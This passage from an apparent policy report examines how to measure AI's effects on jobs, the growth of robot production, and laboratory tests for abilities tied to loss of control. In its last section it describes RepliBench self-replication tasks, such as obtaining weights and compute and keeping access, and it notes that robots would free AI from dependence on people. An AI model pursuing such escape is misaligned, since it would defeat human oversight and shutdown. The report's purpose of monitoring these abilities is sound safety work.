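| Claude usage | A few weeks for the first release | Millions of conversations, but only Anthropic's users | AI company |
| Online job adverts | Days or weeks | Advertised vacancies only | Mostly private firms |

A public body's indicator may be less independent than it looks if it relies on measures or data from AI companies. California's claims data are official, but OpenAI staff helped develop one of the exposure measures and Anthropic produced the other. The US exposure categories depend partly on records from Anthropic and Microsoft. There is no sign that any of these companies distorted the scores, and publishing results on several measures limits the damage if one is flawed.

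A survey's size determines how small a change it can detect. If a monthly survey reaches 1,000 recent graduates and finds that 6% are unemployed, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points either way, so a rise to 7% could easily be chance. Counts of benefit claims have little sampling error because the state records almost every claim.

A larger sample doesn't remove the bias that arises when some groups are less likely to reply than others. Response rates to household surveys have fallen in both Britain and the United States. Suppose a survey invites 10,000 people, of whom 10% are unemployed. If 70% of those in work reply but only 50% of the unemployed do, the survey will put unemployment at 7.4%. If the response rate among the unemployed then drops to 40%, the estimate falls to 6.0% even though actual unemployment hasn't changed. Statisticians correct for this by giving more weight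 to groups that reply less often, such as young men, but the correction fails if unemployed young men are less likely to reply than employed ones.

Several groups are missing from more than one source. Benefit claims omit most self-employed people, so a freelance translator whose clients switch to AI will not appear in California's tracker. The tracker will also miss people who immediately find worse-paid work and people who give up and leave the labour force. Surveys of firms don't reach firms that have closed.

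People who were never hired are the hardest to find. A graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance and doesn't appear in any company's payroll. Even young people who have worked are less likely to claim. Hyman and colleagues give this as the reason their tracker shows no disproportionate rise in claims among the young, although payroll studies have found falling employment in that group. California's chart leaves out claimants aged 16 to 25 because there are so few of them, though the downloadable data include them. To find graduates who were never hired, a monitor could link education and tax records and see how many of each year's graduates have a job after six months, in what occupation and at what pay.

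## Deciding whether AI caused a change in employment

Job vacancies in Britain have nearly halved since their 2022 peak, and AI chatbots came into general use over the same period. *Canaries in the column?*, Schlicht's August 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, examines whether AI contributed to the decline.

Schlicht ranked 26 broad groups of occupations by exposure to AI, using a composite of several published scores. Schlicht then compared year-on-year growth in online job adverts in 2019 with growth from 2023 to early 2026. Adverts fell 15% in the most exposed third of occupations, 10% in the middle third and 6% in the least exposed third. Some of the sharpest falls were in customer service (23%) and administrative work (22%).

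Across the 26 groups, the rank correlation between exposure and advert growth was -0.70. A value of -1 would mean that more exposed groups had lower growth without exception. When Schlicht repeated the calculation for whole industries, the correlation was +0.08, which is practically no relationship.

### Why the nine-point gap is not AI's effect

Adverts fell by 15% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the other group. The difference of nine percentage points equals AI's effect only if adverts in both groups would have fallen by the same amount without AI, which is doubtful. The exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, which also moved to remote work, and some of their employers had hired too many people after the pandemic. Both would widen the gap. Britain also raised its minimum wage and employers' National Insurance contributions, which could have narrowed the gap because they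 probably affected low-paid work such as cleaning more than office work. The true effect of AI could therefore be smaller or larger than nine points.

The strong correlation doesn't settle this, because it measures how consistently the two orderings match, not how large the falls were. It would still have been -0.70 if every fall had been a tenth as large.

Schlicht attributes the missing signal across industries to the mix of occupations within each industry. Professional services firms, for example, employ both accountants and building services staff. Highly exposed occupations make up 84% of employment in finance. If they made up 10% in another industry, and adverts fell 15% for exposed occupations and 6% for all others, adverts would fall 13.6% in finance and 6.9% in the other industry. The gap between the two industries would be 6.7 percentage points, compared with nine between the two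 groups of occupations.

Mixing alone therefore weakens the signal without eliminating it. Something else must have hidden the rest, such as a downturn in industries with few exposed jobs. The data also differ, since the occupational calculation counts online adverts and the industry one uses an official vacancy survey. Schlicht's explanation is plausible, but a monitor should still report the industry result next to the occupational one.

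### Comparing groups before and after AI

Most studies of AI and employment use a method called difference-in-differences. It compares how much an exposed group changed after AI arrived with how much a less exposed group changed over the same period:

estimated effect = change in the exposed group − change in the less exposed group.

Suppose a country has 100 young office clerks and 100 young care workers when ChatGPT comes out in November 2022. Two and a half years later, it has 95 clerks and 105 care workers. Employment fell by 5% among the clerks and rose by 5% among the care workers, so the estimated effect is −5 − 5 = −10 percentage points. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general recession, cancels out.

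The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together beforehand. If clerks had already been falling behind care workers by four points a year, a ten-point gap after two and a half years would only continue that trend. Schlicht could do little to check this, because the advert series starts in 2018 and gives only one year of growth before the pandemic.

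Even if the trends would have been parallel, the result is a relative change, not a count of lost jobs. In the example, five people who would have become clerks may have become care workers instead, which would create the ten-point gap without changing total employment.

### Young workers in American payroll data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compared occupations using records from ADP, which processes pay for over 26 million US workers. The main sample is a fixed set of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people full-time. The August 2026 update follows these firms from January 2021 to June 2026.

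There were no widespread job losses in the sample. Employment grew about 6% after November 2022, and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose about 10% in the other three. If employment in the two most exposed fifths had also risen 10%, it would have reached 110% of its November 2022 level instead of 89%, so it was 19% short. In the data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

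Total employment in this age group fell only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in more exposed ones, so it would be badly wrong to say that AI has destroyed 19% of young people's jobs.

Some details point towards AI. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, so a general slump in those occupations is an unlikely explanation. The declines were also steepest where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, and there was no similar pattern where they mostly use it to help them do tasks themselves. Firms adjusted by hiring fewer young people, and dismissals and resignations did not rise.

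The parallel-trends assumption looks weaker. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic boom, and has since lost about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 points of that fall to the end of the boom, and note that the gap had returned to its pre-pandemic level by November 2022. The remaining 17 points need another explanation, which could be AI. But the two groups had already moved 13 points apart and back again for unrelated reasons, so comparing them is not an ideal way to measure AI's effect.

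Without any adjustment, young people's employment grew about 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to 9 points, which was only weakly significant. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the adjustment correctly removes that effect. But it may also remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is particularly good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. Few comparisons in the data could settle which figure is better, since no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

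ADP's clients also differ from the rest of the economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and disagree mainly on education, health and public administration, where a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may account for part of the difference. The finding is therefore much better supported for office-based industries than for the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present it as a description rather than an estimate of AI's effect.

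### The occupational mix

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks for AI's effects in the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, by the researchers who did the work, reports that the mix was broadly stable over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. According to Fortune (2026), the lab's report described "stability, not major disruption" across the economy and called anxiety about AI's effects on jobs largely speculative.

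This doesn't contradict the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022. An 11% fall in that group is at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, which would hardly change the national mix. Tracking the mix is a good way to detect mass displacement, but not its early stages. Even a large change in the mix wouldn't identify AI as the cause, because the mix also changes for other reasons, such as an ageing population needing more nurses.

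The think tank EIG (2025) found that American workers who are highly exposed to AI earn more and are less likely to be unemployed than less exposed workers. They are also more likely to have degrees, and they had these advantages before chatbots existed. The comparison is therefore reassuring about their present position but weak evidence of what AI has changed.

### British firms and Danish workers

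Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, analysed millions of British job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. Firms whose staff were highly exposed to AI cut employment by 4.5% on average after ChatGPT's release, according to King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025). Most of the decline was in junior positions. The starting date is a weakness because many firms were hiring unusually fast in 2021 and 2022. A technology company that hired too many people then and later cut back would look like one that had replaced staff with AI.

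Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey later compared job postings in 39 countries. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that occupations with many tasks that AI could automate had 6.1% fewer postings on average after ChatGPT's release. Evidence from so many countries makes it less likely that purely British causes, such as higher National Insurance, explain the difference. It is weaker evidence against causes that reached many countries at about the same time, such as remote work.

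These studies all infer AI's effect from exposure. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) instead uses surveys that asked Danish workers whether they and their employers used chatbots, linked to official records of pay and hours. The surveys, in late 2023 and 2024, covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations (described in an earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*). Most employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, and workers reported becoming more productive. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release there was no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates ruled out effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for heavy users and for early-career jobs.

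Measuring actual use is an advantage, but it creates another problem because firms choose whether to adopt AI. Early adopters may be growing faster than their rivals anyway, which could hide job losses. The Danish data also end in late 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, and a survey of employed people can't include graduates who weren't hired. The workplace figures should still show a fall in hiring if it reduces the total hours that adopting firms record. The Danish result is good evidence that widespread chatbot use need not quickly reduce work, but much weaker evidence about how agents will affect it.

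### Remote work as a rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that many studies have mistaken the effects of remote work for those of AI. It suggests that remote work makes junior staff more expensive to supervise and slower to learn. A firm that hires a trainee is partly investing in a future senior employee, so the investment is worth less if training takes longer. In one study the paper cites, software engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback, and the youngest and newest engineers gained the most.

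AI and remote work affect largely the same occupations, which makes their effects on employment difficult to separate. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between exposure to AI and exposure to remote work was 0.77. Software developers are near the top of both rankings and electricians are near the bottom.

Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the US, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They first measured how the junior share of new hires changed with each kind of exposure separately, and then with both together. The table shows the change in that share for a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure, a common unit based on how much exposure varies between occupations.

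| Exposure | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | -1.7 percentage points | -1.4 percentage points |
| Generative AI | -1.3 percentage points | -0.4 percentage points |

AI looks almost as important as remote work in explaining the shift from junior to senior hiring when the two are analyzed separately, but most of its apparent effect disappears when they are analyzed together. Financial analysts are about two standard deviations more exposed to remote work than construction carpenters. The estimates imply that, by 2025, about one in 20 new analyst hires had switched from junior to senior, relative to carpenters.

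Lambert and Schindler also compared firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–2022 with firms that hadn't but had similar exposure to both AI and remote work. The junior share later fell by about one percentage point more in the firms that had advertised remote jobs. They had no equivalent data on which firms used AI, so their test of remote work was better than their test of AI. Their result also may not hold in every case, because in one of their analyses of British hiring, AI exposure still predicted a fall after they accounted for remote work.

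Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a very different result when they added the same remote-work measure to the payroll data. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers shrank only from 18 to 15 points. They then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They suspect the disagreement comes from differences in the data, though neither team has shown that the other is wrong. ADP has payroll records and workers' ages, while Lambert and Schindler relied on online profiles and a data company's classification of which jobs are junior.

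The timing of the decline is evidence both for and against AI as the cause. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in the economist David Deming's newsletter Forked Lightning, notes that the junior share of hires began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. AI can't have started that decline. But most firms had settled their remote-work arrangements by then, and the payroll gap kept growing until mid-2026, while AI improved.

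The effects of remote work and AI may also interact. Deming suggests that remote work turned routine office tasks into self-contained digital tasks that software could take over. If he is right, a firm may have stopped hiring juniors because it had gone remote and could then hand their tasks to AI. There would then be no correct way to divide the lost jobs between remote work and AI.

### Interest rates and other rivals

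US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher borrowing costs discourage firms from expanding, and firms that stop expanding usually stop hiring before they lay people off. This hurts young people most because they are looking for their first jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Accounting for this left the 18-point gap almost unchanged. Occupations that are sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, so higher rates should, if anything, have narrowed the gap. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked and started to fall. However, the estimates come from before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make goods, so they may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies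 and other employers of office workers.

A general freeze in hiring could have a similar effect, since exposed jobs more often require a degree and their workers enter the labour market later. However, the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree. A US tax change in 2022 made software development more expensive because firms could no longer deduct its costs immediately, but the gap is similar when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

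The explanations make different predictions, so better evidence could separate them.

| Test | If AI is the cause | If remote work is the cause | If interest rates are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs that people do on site, such as bank tellers and receptionists | Junior hiring falls | Little change | Falls only where employers depend on borrowing |
| Jobs that people can do remotely but AI can't easily do, such as therapy | Little change | Junior hiring falls | Falls only where employers depend on borrowing |
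| Firms call staff back to the office | No recovery | Junior hiring recovers | No recovery |
| Interest rates fall | No recovery | No recovery | Hiring recovers |
| Similar firms adopt AI at different times | Hiring falls after each firm adopts | No pattern by adoption date | No pattern by adoption date |

In the payroll data, young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, even among jobs where remote work was impractical. This counts against remote work as the only cause. The last test would be the most informative, but it needs reliable dates of adoption for many firms, and researchers can't identify the firms in ADP's records to match them to other data on AI use. Governments could help by linking surveys of AI adoption to payroll or tax records, as Denmark's system allows.

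On present evidence, AI has probably contributed to weak hiring of young Americans in office jobs exposed to it, but no study has established how much. There is no good evidence that AI has reduced total employment.

### A checklist for claims that AI has cost jobs

1. Who is making the claim? An employer may find it more flattering to blame AI than to admit that sales are weak. Denials aren't decisive either. When Amazon cut jobs while investing heavily in AI, it said that it was reducing bureaucracy, Fortune reports. Ask which tasks the departing staff did and what does them now.
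2. What exactly fell? Adverts can fall while employment holds steady. The junior share of hires can fall because a firm recruited more senior staff, even if it took on as many juniors as before.
3. Did the employers use AI before the fall? If they did, check whether the fall is larger where adoption is higher. Young people's employment in the most exposed US occupations fell by about 19% in the states that used Claude most, and by least in the states that used it least.
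4. What is the comparison group? Young and experienced workers in the same occupation are often a better comparison than software developers and carpenters, because a slump in demand for software affects both age groups.
5. Did the groups move together beforehand? The data should reach back before 2020. A series that begins during the pandemic boom will make any return to normal look like a loss.
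6. Could the data separate AI from its rivals? Adding a control for remote work or education isn't enough if nearly every exposed occupation also has many remote workers or graduates.
7. Does the result survive in other data? It should hold under more than one exposure score, and preferably in a source that covers the whole workforce. If it holds for occupations but disappears for industries, the analyst should explain why.
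8. If the claim is that AI had no effect, how large an effect could the study have missed? The Danish study could rule out anything above 2%. The American Community Survey's estimate for young workers was a gap of 2.2 points, but the data were compatible with anything from a 5.5-point loss to a 1.1-point gain, so "no significant effect" there means only that the survey couldn't tell.
9. Is the figure relative or absolute? Before converting a gap between two groups into a number of lost jobs, check whether employment rose in the comparison group and whether workers moved there.

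## Tracking robots and physical automation

Capable robots would extend displacement to manual jobs such as cleaning, building and care work, which exposure scores based on language models don't cover.

Robots also affect how much power an AI system could have. AI now depends on people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres, so people who lost control of a system could in principle stop doing that work. They would lose this option if robots could do all of it. Even without such robots, a system might get people to help it by paying or tricking them, but needing their help would still limit it.

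### The argument for a self-expanding robot industry

Once robots can do all the work of making robots, a larger robot workforce can build the next generation faster. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that this feedback could make physical production grow extremely quickly. They call their paper a rough research note. They expect the process to start after AI has automated much cognitive work, partly because data on physical tasks is scarce. They also expect it to be slower at first than AI progress, partly because building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI model.

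In the first of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages, AI directs human workers. It could watch them through phone cameras, advise them as they work and coordinate large projects. They estimate a roughly tenfold rise in physical output by multiplying the gains from more productive workers (2×), better-run firms (3×) and office staff moving into manual jobs (2×). The first two gains may overlap, since well-run firms are productive partly because their workers are productive.

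Robots then replace the workers. If the factories, machines and robots can together make all their own parts, no single robot has to copy itself. The last and most speculative stage is nanotechnology, in which near-atomic-scale machines reproduce faster because small things are quicker to build.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the robot industry could at first double in about a year, with today's hardware and plentiful AI to control it. The number of robots worldwide most recently took six years to double. One of their calculations starts from US manufacturers, which added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the paper prints billions, apparently by mistake). If they had produced only physical capital, their stock of it would have doubled in about two years, and better management by AI might shorten that to one.

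The other calculation is of how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive as the average person would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would repay a cost of $100,000 in five months. The expense of building new factories quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human engineers and managers lower it to about one year.

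One appendix ends with a looser estimate of "a few years", so one to a few years is a fairer summary. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The two estimates aren't independent, because both rely on US industrial data and Binder helped suggest the factory calculation to Davidson and Hadshar.

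Growth would then accelerate as producers learned to make robots more cheaply. Judging from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the first three doublings take a year each and the growth rate doubles after every three, the next three take 18 months in total and the three after that take nine months. If this pattern continues, doubling times become tiny within about six years of the start. Other starting values give very different dates.

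| Initial doubling time | Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time from full automation to extremely fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | About 2 years |
| 1 year | 3 | About 6 years |
| 1 year | 5 | About 10 years |
| 3 years | 5 | About 30 years |

Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that such speeds are physically possible, but they don't show that an industry that also has to make chips and steel could reach them.

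### Reliability, demand, materials and energy

Both calculations assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies. If the $100,000 humanoid worked a single eight-hour shift at an average worker's pace, it would take two and a half years to pay for itself, not counting the construction of new factories. Much of the argument therefore depends on reliability, which a monitor can measure.

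The payback calculation also values robots' work at today's wages. A large increase in the number of robots would lower the price of manual work, so later robots would take longer to repay their cost unless they also became cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar expect demand to stay strong because robots could make everyone materially rich, and because rival states would want the military technology. States could still want robots for military use even if wages fell.

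They reply that material shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have found substitutes, used less or improved mining. That record comes from economies that grew far more slowly than the one they describe. If an economy doubles every year, a substitute that takes ten years to develop would arrive too late to prevent a shortage.

Components could run short before raw materials do. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) examined the supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Even if no other industry bought reducers, current world output would support about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think suppliers could raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand were very strong.

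In Davidson and Hadshar's account, energy sets the final limit on growth. About 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids if each used as little energy as a human body. Slow construction of power stations and grids could hold growth back long before it reached that limit.

Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. They assume that people run the expansion and mostly leave out robots building robots. Billions of people do physical work, so 10 million robots would equal less than 1% of them. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Factory construction and orders for reducers are therefore promising leading indicators of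 a surge in robot production.

### Installations and robot density

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). The number in use rose 9% to 5 million. The federation, an industry body, forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which implies growth of about 8% a year.

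China installed 354,000 of the robots, up 20%. The rest of the world installed about 250,000 in both 2024 and 2025, so practically all the growth was in China. Installations rose 12% in the United States but fell 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany.

Robot density adjusts for the size of a country's workforce:

robot density = industrial robots in use ÷ manufacturing workers × 10,000.

Robot density is the usual measure for comparing countries, but revisions to the data can change it more than changes in the number of robots do. The 2023 column below comes from Evertiq's *Global robot density in factories have doubled in seven years*. The later columns come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026) and its November update, *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026).

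| | 2023, as first published | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 162 | 132 | 152 |
| South Korea | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| United States | 295 | 307 | 323 |
| China | 470 | 166 | 193 |

China's reported robot density fell by about two-thirds in 2024 because the federation switched to updated Chinese employment data. On the new basis, density rose 17% that year, from about 142 in 2023. The old 2023 figure had therefore overstated China's automation more than threefold. South Korea's density fell in 2025 even though its factories installed 30,000 new robots, so a change in its number of workers may have contributed.

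Robot density also rises when factories lay people off. A country with 1,000 robots and 100,000 factory workers has a density of 100 robots per 10,000 workers. If 20,000 workers lose their jobs, density rises to 125 without any new robots. A monitor should therefore publish the number of robots and the number of workers separately.

Neither measure covers robots outside factories. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). Robots could eliminate warehouse jobs with little change in the robot density of factories.

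### Humanoids shipped and humanoids working

The federation counted humanoids for the first time in its 2025 data and found about 7,000 sales, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000. The Chinese company Unitree alone shipped more than 5,500, according to its prospectus, as reported in Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

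These counts cover different robots. The federation's total excludes consumer and military humanoids but includes machines without legs, while Unitree's figure excludes its wheeled two-armed robots. Dividing Unitree's shipments by the federation's total would give a market share of nearly 80%, which is probably far too high.

Far fewer humanoids are doing useful work. The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that research institutions and companies using the robots to collect AI training data bought many of the humanoids. Carmakers were running trials with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants. The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing* (2026) reports that demand for Unitree's kind of robot comes mostly from universities and government-backed projects, and that the company's own prospectus calls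 large-scale commercial adoption uncertain.

Humanoid production doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025. Extending that trend gives 75 million robots in 2031, but Denain and Rivière say the current growth is probably anomalous, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers don't need the robots to work. Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million shipments by 2030, while the market researcher IDC expects more than 510,000, according to Xinhua's *China's Unitree launches IPO process amid humanoid robotics boom* (2026). Even a correct shipment forecast wouldn't show how many people the robots would replace.

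Announced capacity is even weaker evidence of deployment. Agility Robotics' RoboFab plant in the United States has a stated target of 10,000 humanoids a year, while Denain and Rivière put its output at 150 to 500. A monitor can record whether each batch of robots is announced, ordered, delivered or doing regular work for a customer, and count only those doing regular work as deployed.

### Price, failures and unfamiliar tasks

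Davidson and Hadshar cite production costs of about $30,000 to $150,000 for a humanoid robot, and a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had recently fallen 40% a year. According to Denain and Rivière, four-legged robots now start at about $1,600, and Chinese makers charge over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics.

The cost of an hour of useful work matters more for worker displacement than a robot's purchase price. A $60,000 robot that works 4,000 hours a year for three years costs $5 an hour. If it works only half that time, it costs $10 an hour. If every four robots also need a technician earning $30 an hour to supervise them, the total rises to $17.50 an hour, and the robot may no longer be cheaper than a person.

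The time between failures determines how much human help a fleet of robots needs. Suppose 1,000 robots run 20 hours a day and each fails once every 20 hours. If each repair takes an hour, the owner needs 125 technicians on eight-hour shifts. If the robots fail once every 200 hours, 13 are enough. Developers should report every human intervention, including remote control, because a robot that an operator takes over every ten minutes may never be counted as having failed. There is no public series of these figures for humanoids. The Standard reports that humanoids still struggle to perform varied tasks for long periods unaided.

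A robot that can tidy the kitchen it trained in may fail in another one. To test this, independent examiners could choose rooms, objects and tasks the developer hasn't seen. They would need many trials, since 18 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 68% to 99%. They should also test whole jobs, because a robot that succeeds at 95% of steps will finish only about 36% of 20-step jobs if one mistake ruins the job.

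### How much of a robot do robots make?

Industrial arms already help to build other robots, but there is no agreed way to measure the share of robot production done by robots. Human working hours per robot built would be a practical substitute. The RoboFab plant plans to employ 500 people. If each worked 2,000 hours a year and the plant reached its target of 10,000 robots a year, each robot would take 100 hours of human work.

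That figure covers one factory. Even if it fell to ten hours, people might still make nearly all the motors, gearboxes and chips. To judge whether AI could do without people, a monitor would have to count hours across the supply chain, including mining, electricity and repairs, and look for work that robots still can't do at all. One such task could keep the whole system dependent on people, even if robots did 99% of the rest.

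### What earlier robots did to jobs

Industrial robots have been in use long enough for economists to study their effects. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They didn't have robot counts for each market, so they estimated exposure from each market's earlier mix of industries and the spread of robots in each industry. By this measure, a town with many car workers was more exposed than one with many hotel workers.

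American firms might have bought robots because of local conditions that also affected jobs. To reduce this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots in European industries to isolate the part of adoption that came from better technology worldwide. They also checked that the more exposed places were not already declining before 1990.

One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the local population in work by about 0.39 percentage points and wages by about 0.77%, relative to less exposed places. The national estimates were smaller, at 0.2 percentage points and 0.42%, because other places gain when robots make goods cheaper. They are also less certain, because they depend on a model of trade between places. Neither set of estimates can be applied directly to robot density, which counts robots per 10,000 *manufacturing* workers.

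Germany had many more robots per worker but a different result. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that robots displaced manufacturing jobs but that new service jobs fully offset the loss. Many existing factory workers kept their employer and took on new tasks, while most of the harm fell on young people entering the labour market. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) studied industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found higher productivity and no significant fall in total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of employment fell.

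Studies of individual firms can show better employment effects from robots than studies of whole industries. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, in *Robots and Firms* (2021), found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots created jobs on balance. In France, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found in *Competing with Robots* (2020) that adopting firms also grew, but their competitors shrank so much that overall employment fell. A public body that surveyed only the firms with robots would therefore miss any job losses at their competitors.

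Together, these studies are good evidence that robots can harm particular places and groups without causing mass unemployment. They are weaker evidence about general-purpose robots, because they mostly cover machines that do fixed tasks in factories. In Germany, new service jobs offset the manufacturing jobs lost to robots. If robots could also clean offices, stock shelves and care for patients, fewer service jobs would make up the loss.

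### Who collects the figures

| Indicator | Value for 2025–2026 | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed | More than 600,000 in 2025 | Industry federation |
| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | 152 worldwide in 2025 | Industry federation, partly from official employment data |
| Humanoids sold or produced | About 7,000 sold or 16,000 produced in 2025 | Industry federation and researchers |
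| Humanoids doing regular work | No reliable total | Company statements and interviews |
| Price of a humanoid | About $30,000–$150,000 to produce | Sellers and analysts |
| Hours between failures | No comparable figure | Manufacturers and users |
| Success on unfamiliar tasks | No comparable figure | Developers and researchers |
| Share of robot production done by robots | No figure | None |

The federation gathers its data through annual surveys and from national industry associations. It has decades of experience, but it describes itself as the voice of the robotics industry, and participation in its surveys is voluntary.

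Public bodies collect some of the relevant data. The US Census Bureau has asked firms about their use of robots and their spending on robotic equipment, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has surveyed businesses' use of industrial and service robots. Xinhua reports that Chinese customs recorded exports of more than 10,000 "intelligent biomimetic" robots in the first half of 2026. That category may include robot dogs, and export records don't show whether buyers used the robots.

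No official body regularly publishes data on the last five indicators in the table. Governments could start with the robots they buy for hospitals, warehouses and armed forces, and require suppliers to report working hours, failures and human interventions in a common format. Safety regulators could ask for the same records when they certify a robot to work near people.

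## Testing AI systems for abilities that make loss of control possible

An AI system can't escape human control unless it has certain abilities, such as carrying out long plans and keeping copies of itself running. Researchers can test for these in a laboratory before a system does any harm, so test results are among the most promising leading indicators of loss of control.

To turn a test into an indicator, a monitor chooses a step in the argument for loss of control and builds tasks that require the ability that step depends on. It gives the same tasks to each new frontier model and plots the scores against the models' release dates. The trend shows how fast the ability is growing and when the monitor will need harder tasks. A single score means little by itself, because nobody knows what score would be dangerous.

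Test conditions also have to stay the same from one model to the next. Models do better with a good scaffold, the software that lets them use tools and split a job into parts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best scaffolds at one point raised success on a set of programming problems by almost 40% over the best model with a basic scaffold. A laboratory that upgraded its scaffold between two models could mistake the gain for an improvement in the model itself. But testing only with a basic scaffold would understate what a company or a criminal could do with the same model, so it makes sense to test with both a fixed basic scaffold and the best one available.

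The institute usually gives each model ten attempts at a task and plots the best result so far. That line can never fall, even if the newest models do worse than older ones, so a monitor should also publish each model's score.

### Self-replication

A system that could copy itself onto computers outside its owner's control would be much harder to shut down. The institute tracks this ability with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

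The published trend uses 11 of the 20 evaluations. They cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and keeping access to it. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The models did best at the early stages (obtaining money and computing power) but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that the tasks are simplified, so success in them doesn't guarantee success in the real world, where a system would have to complete several stages in sequence undetected. It thought models at the time were unlikely to manage this.

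An average success rate can hide how much the weak stages matter. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of two early stages and 30% of the time at each of two later ones. Its average is 60%, but if the stages are independent, it will complete all four in only about 7% of attempts. But it might get many attempts, and with 50 independent ones, its chance of succeeding at least once would be more than 97%. Each failure would also give people a chance to catch it, so the risk depends on how closely they are watching, which RepliBench doesn't measure.

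Once models have nearly mastered the early stages, the average will rise more slowly even if the later stages are improving fast, so the later stages are better to track. The figures cover only models released by October 2025. Models have since become much better at long tasks, so 60% is probably out of date as an estimate of what the best models can do.

### How to calculate a time horizon

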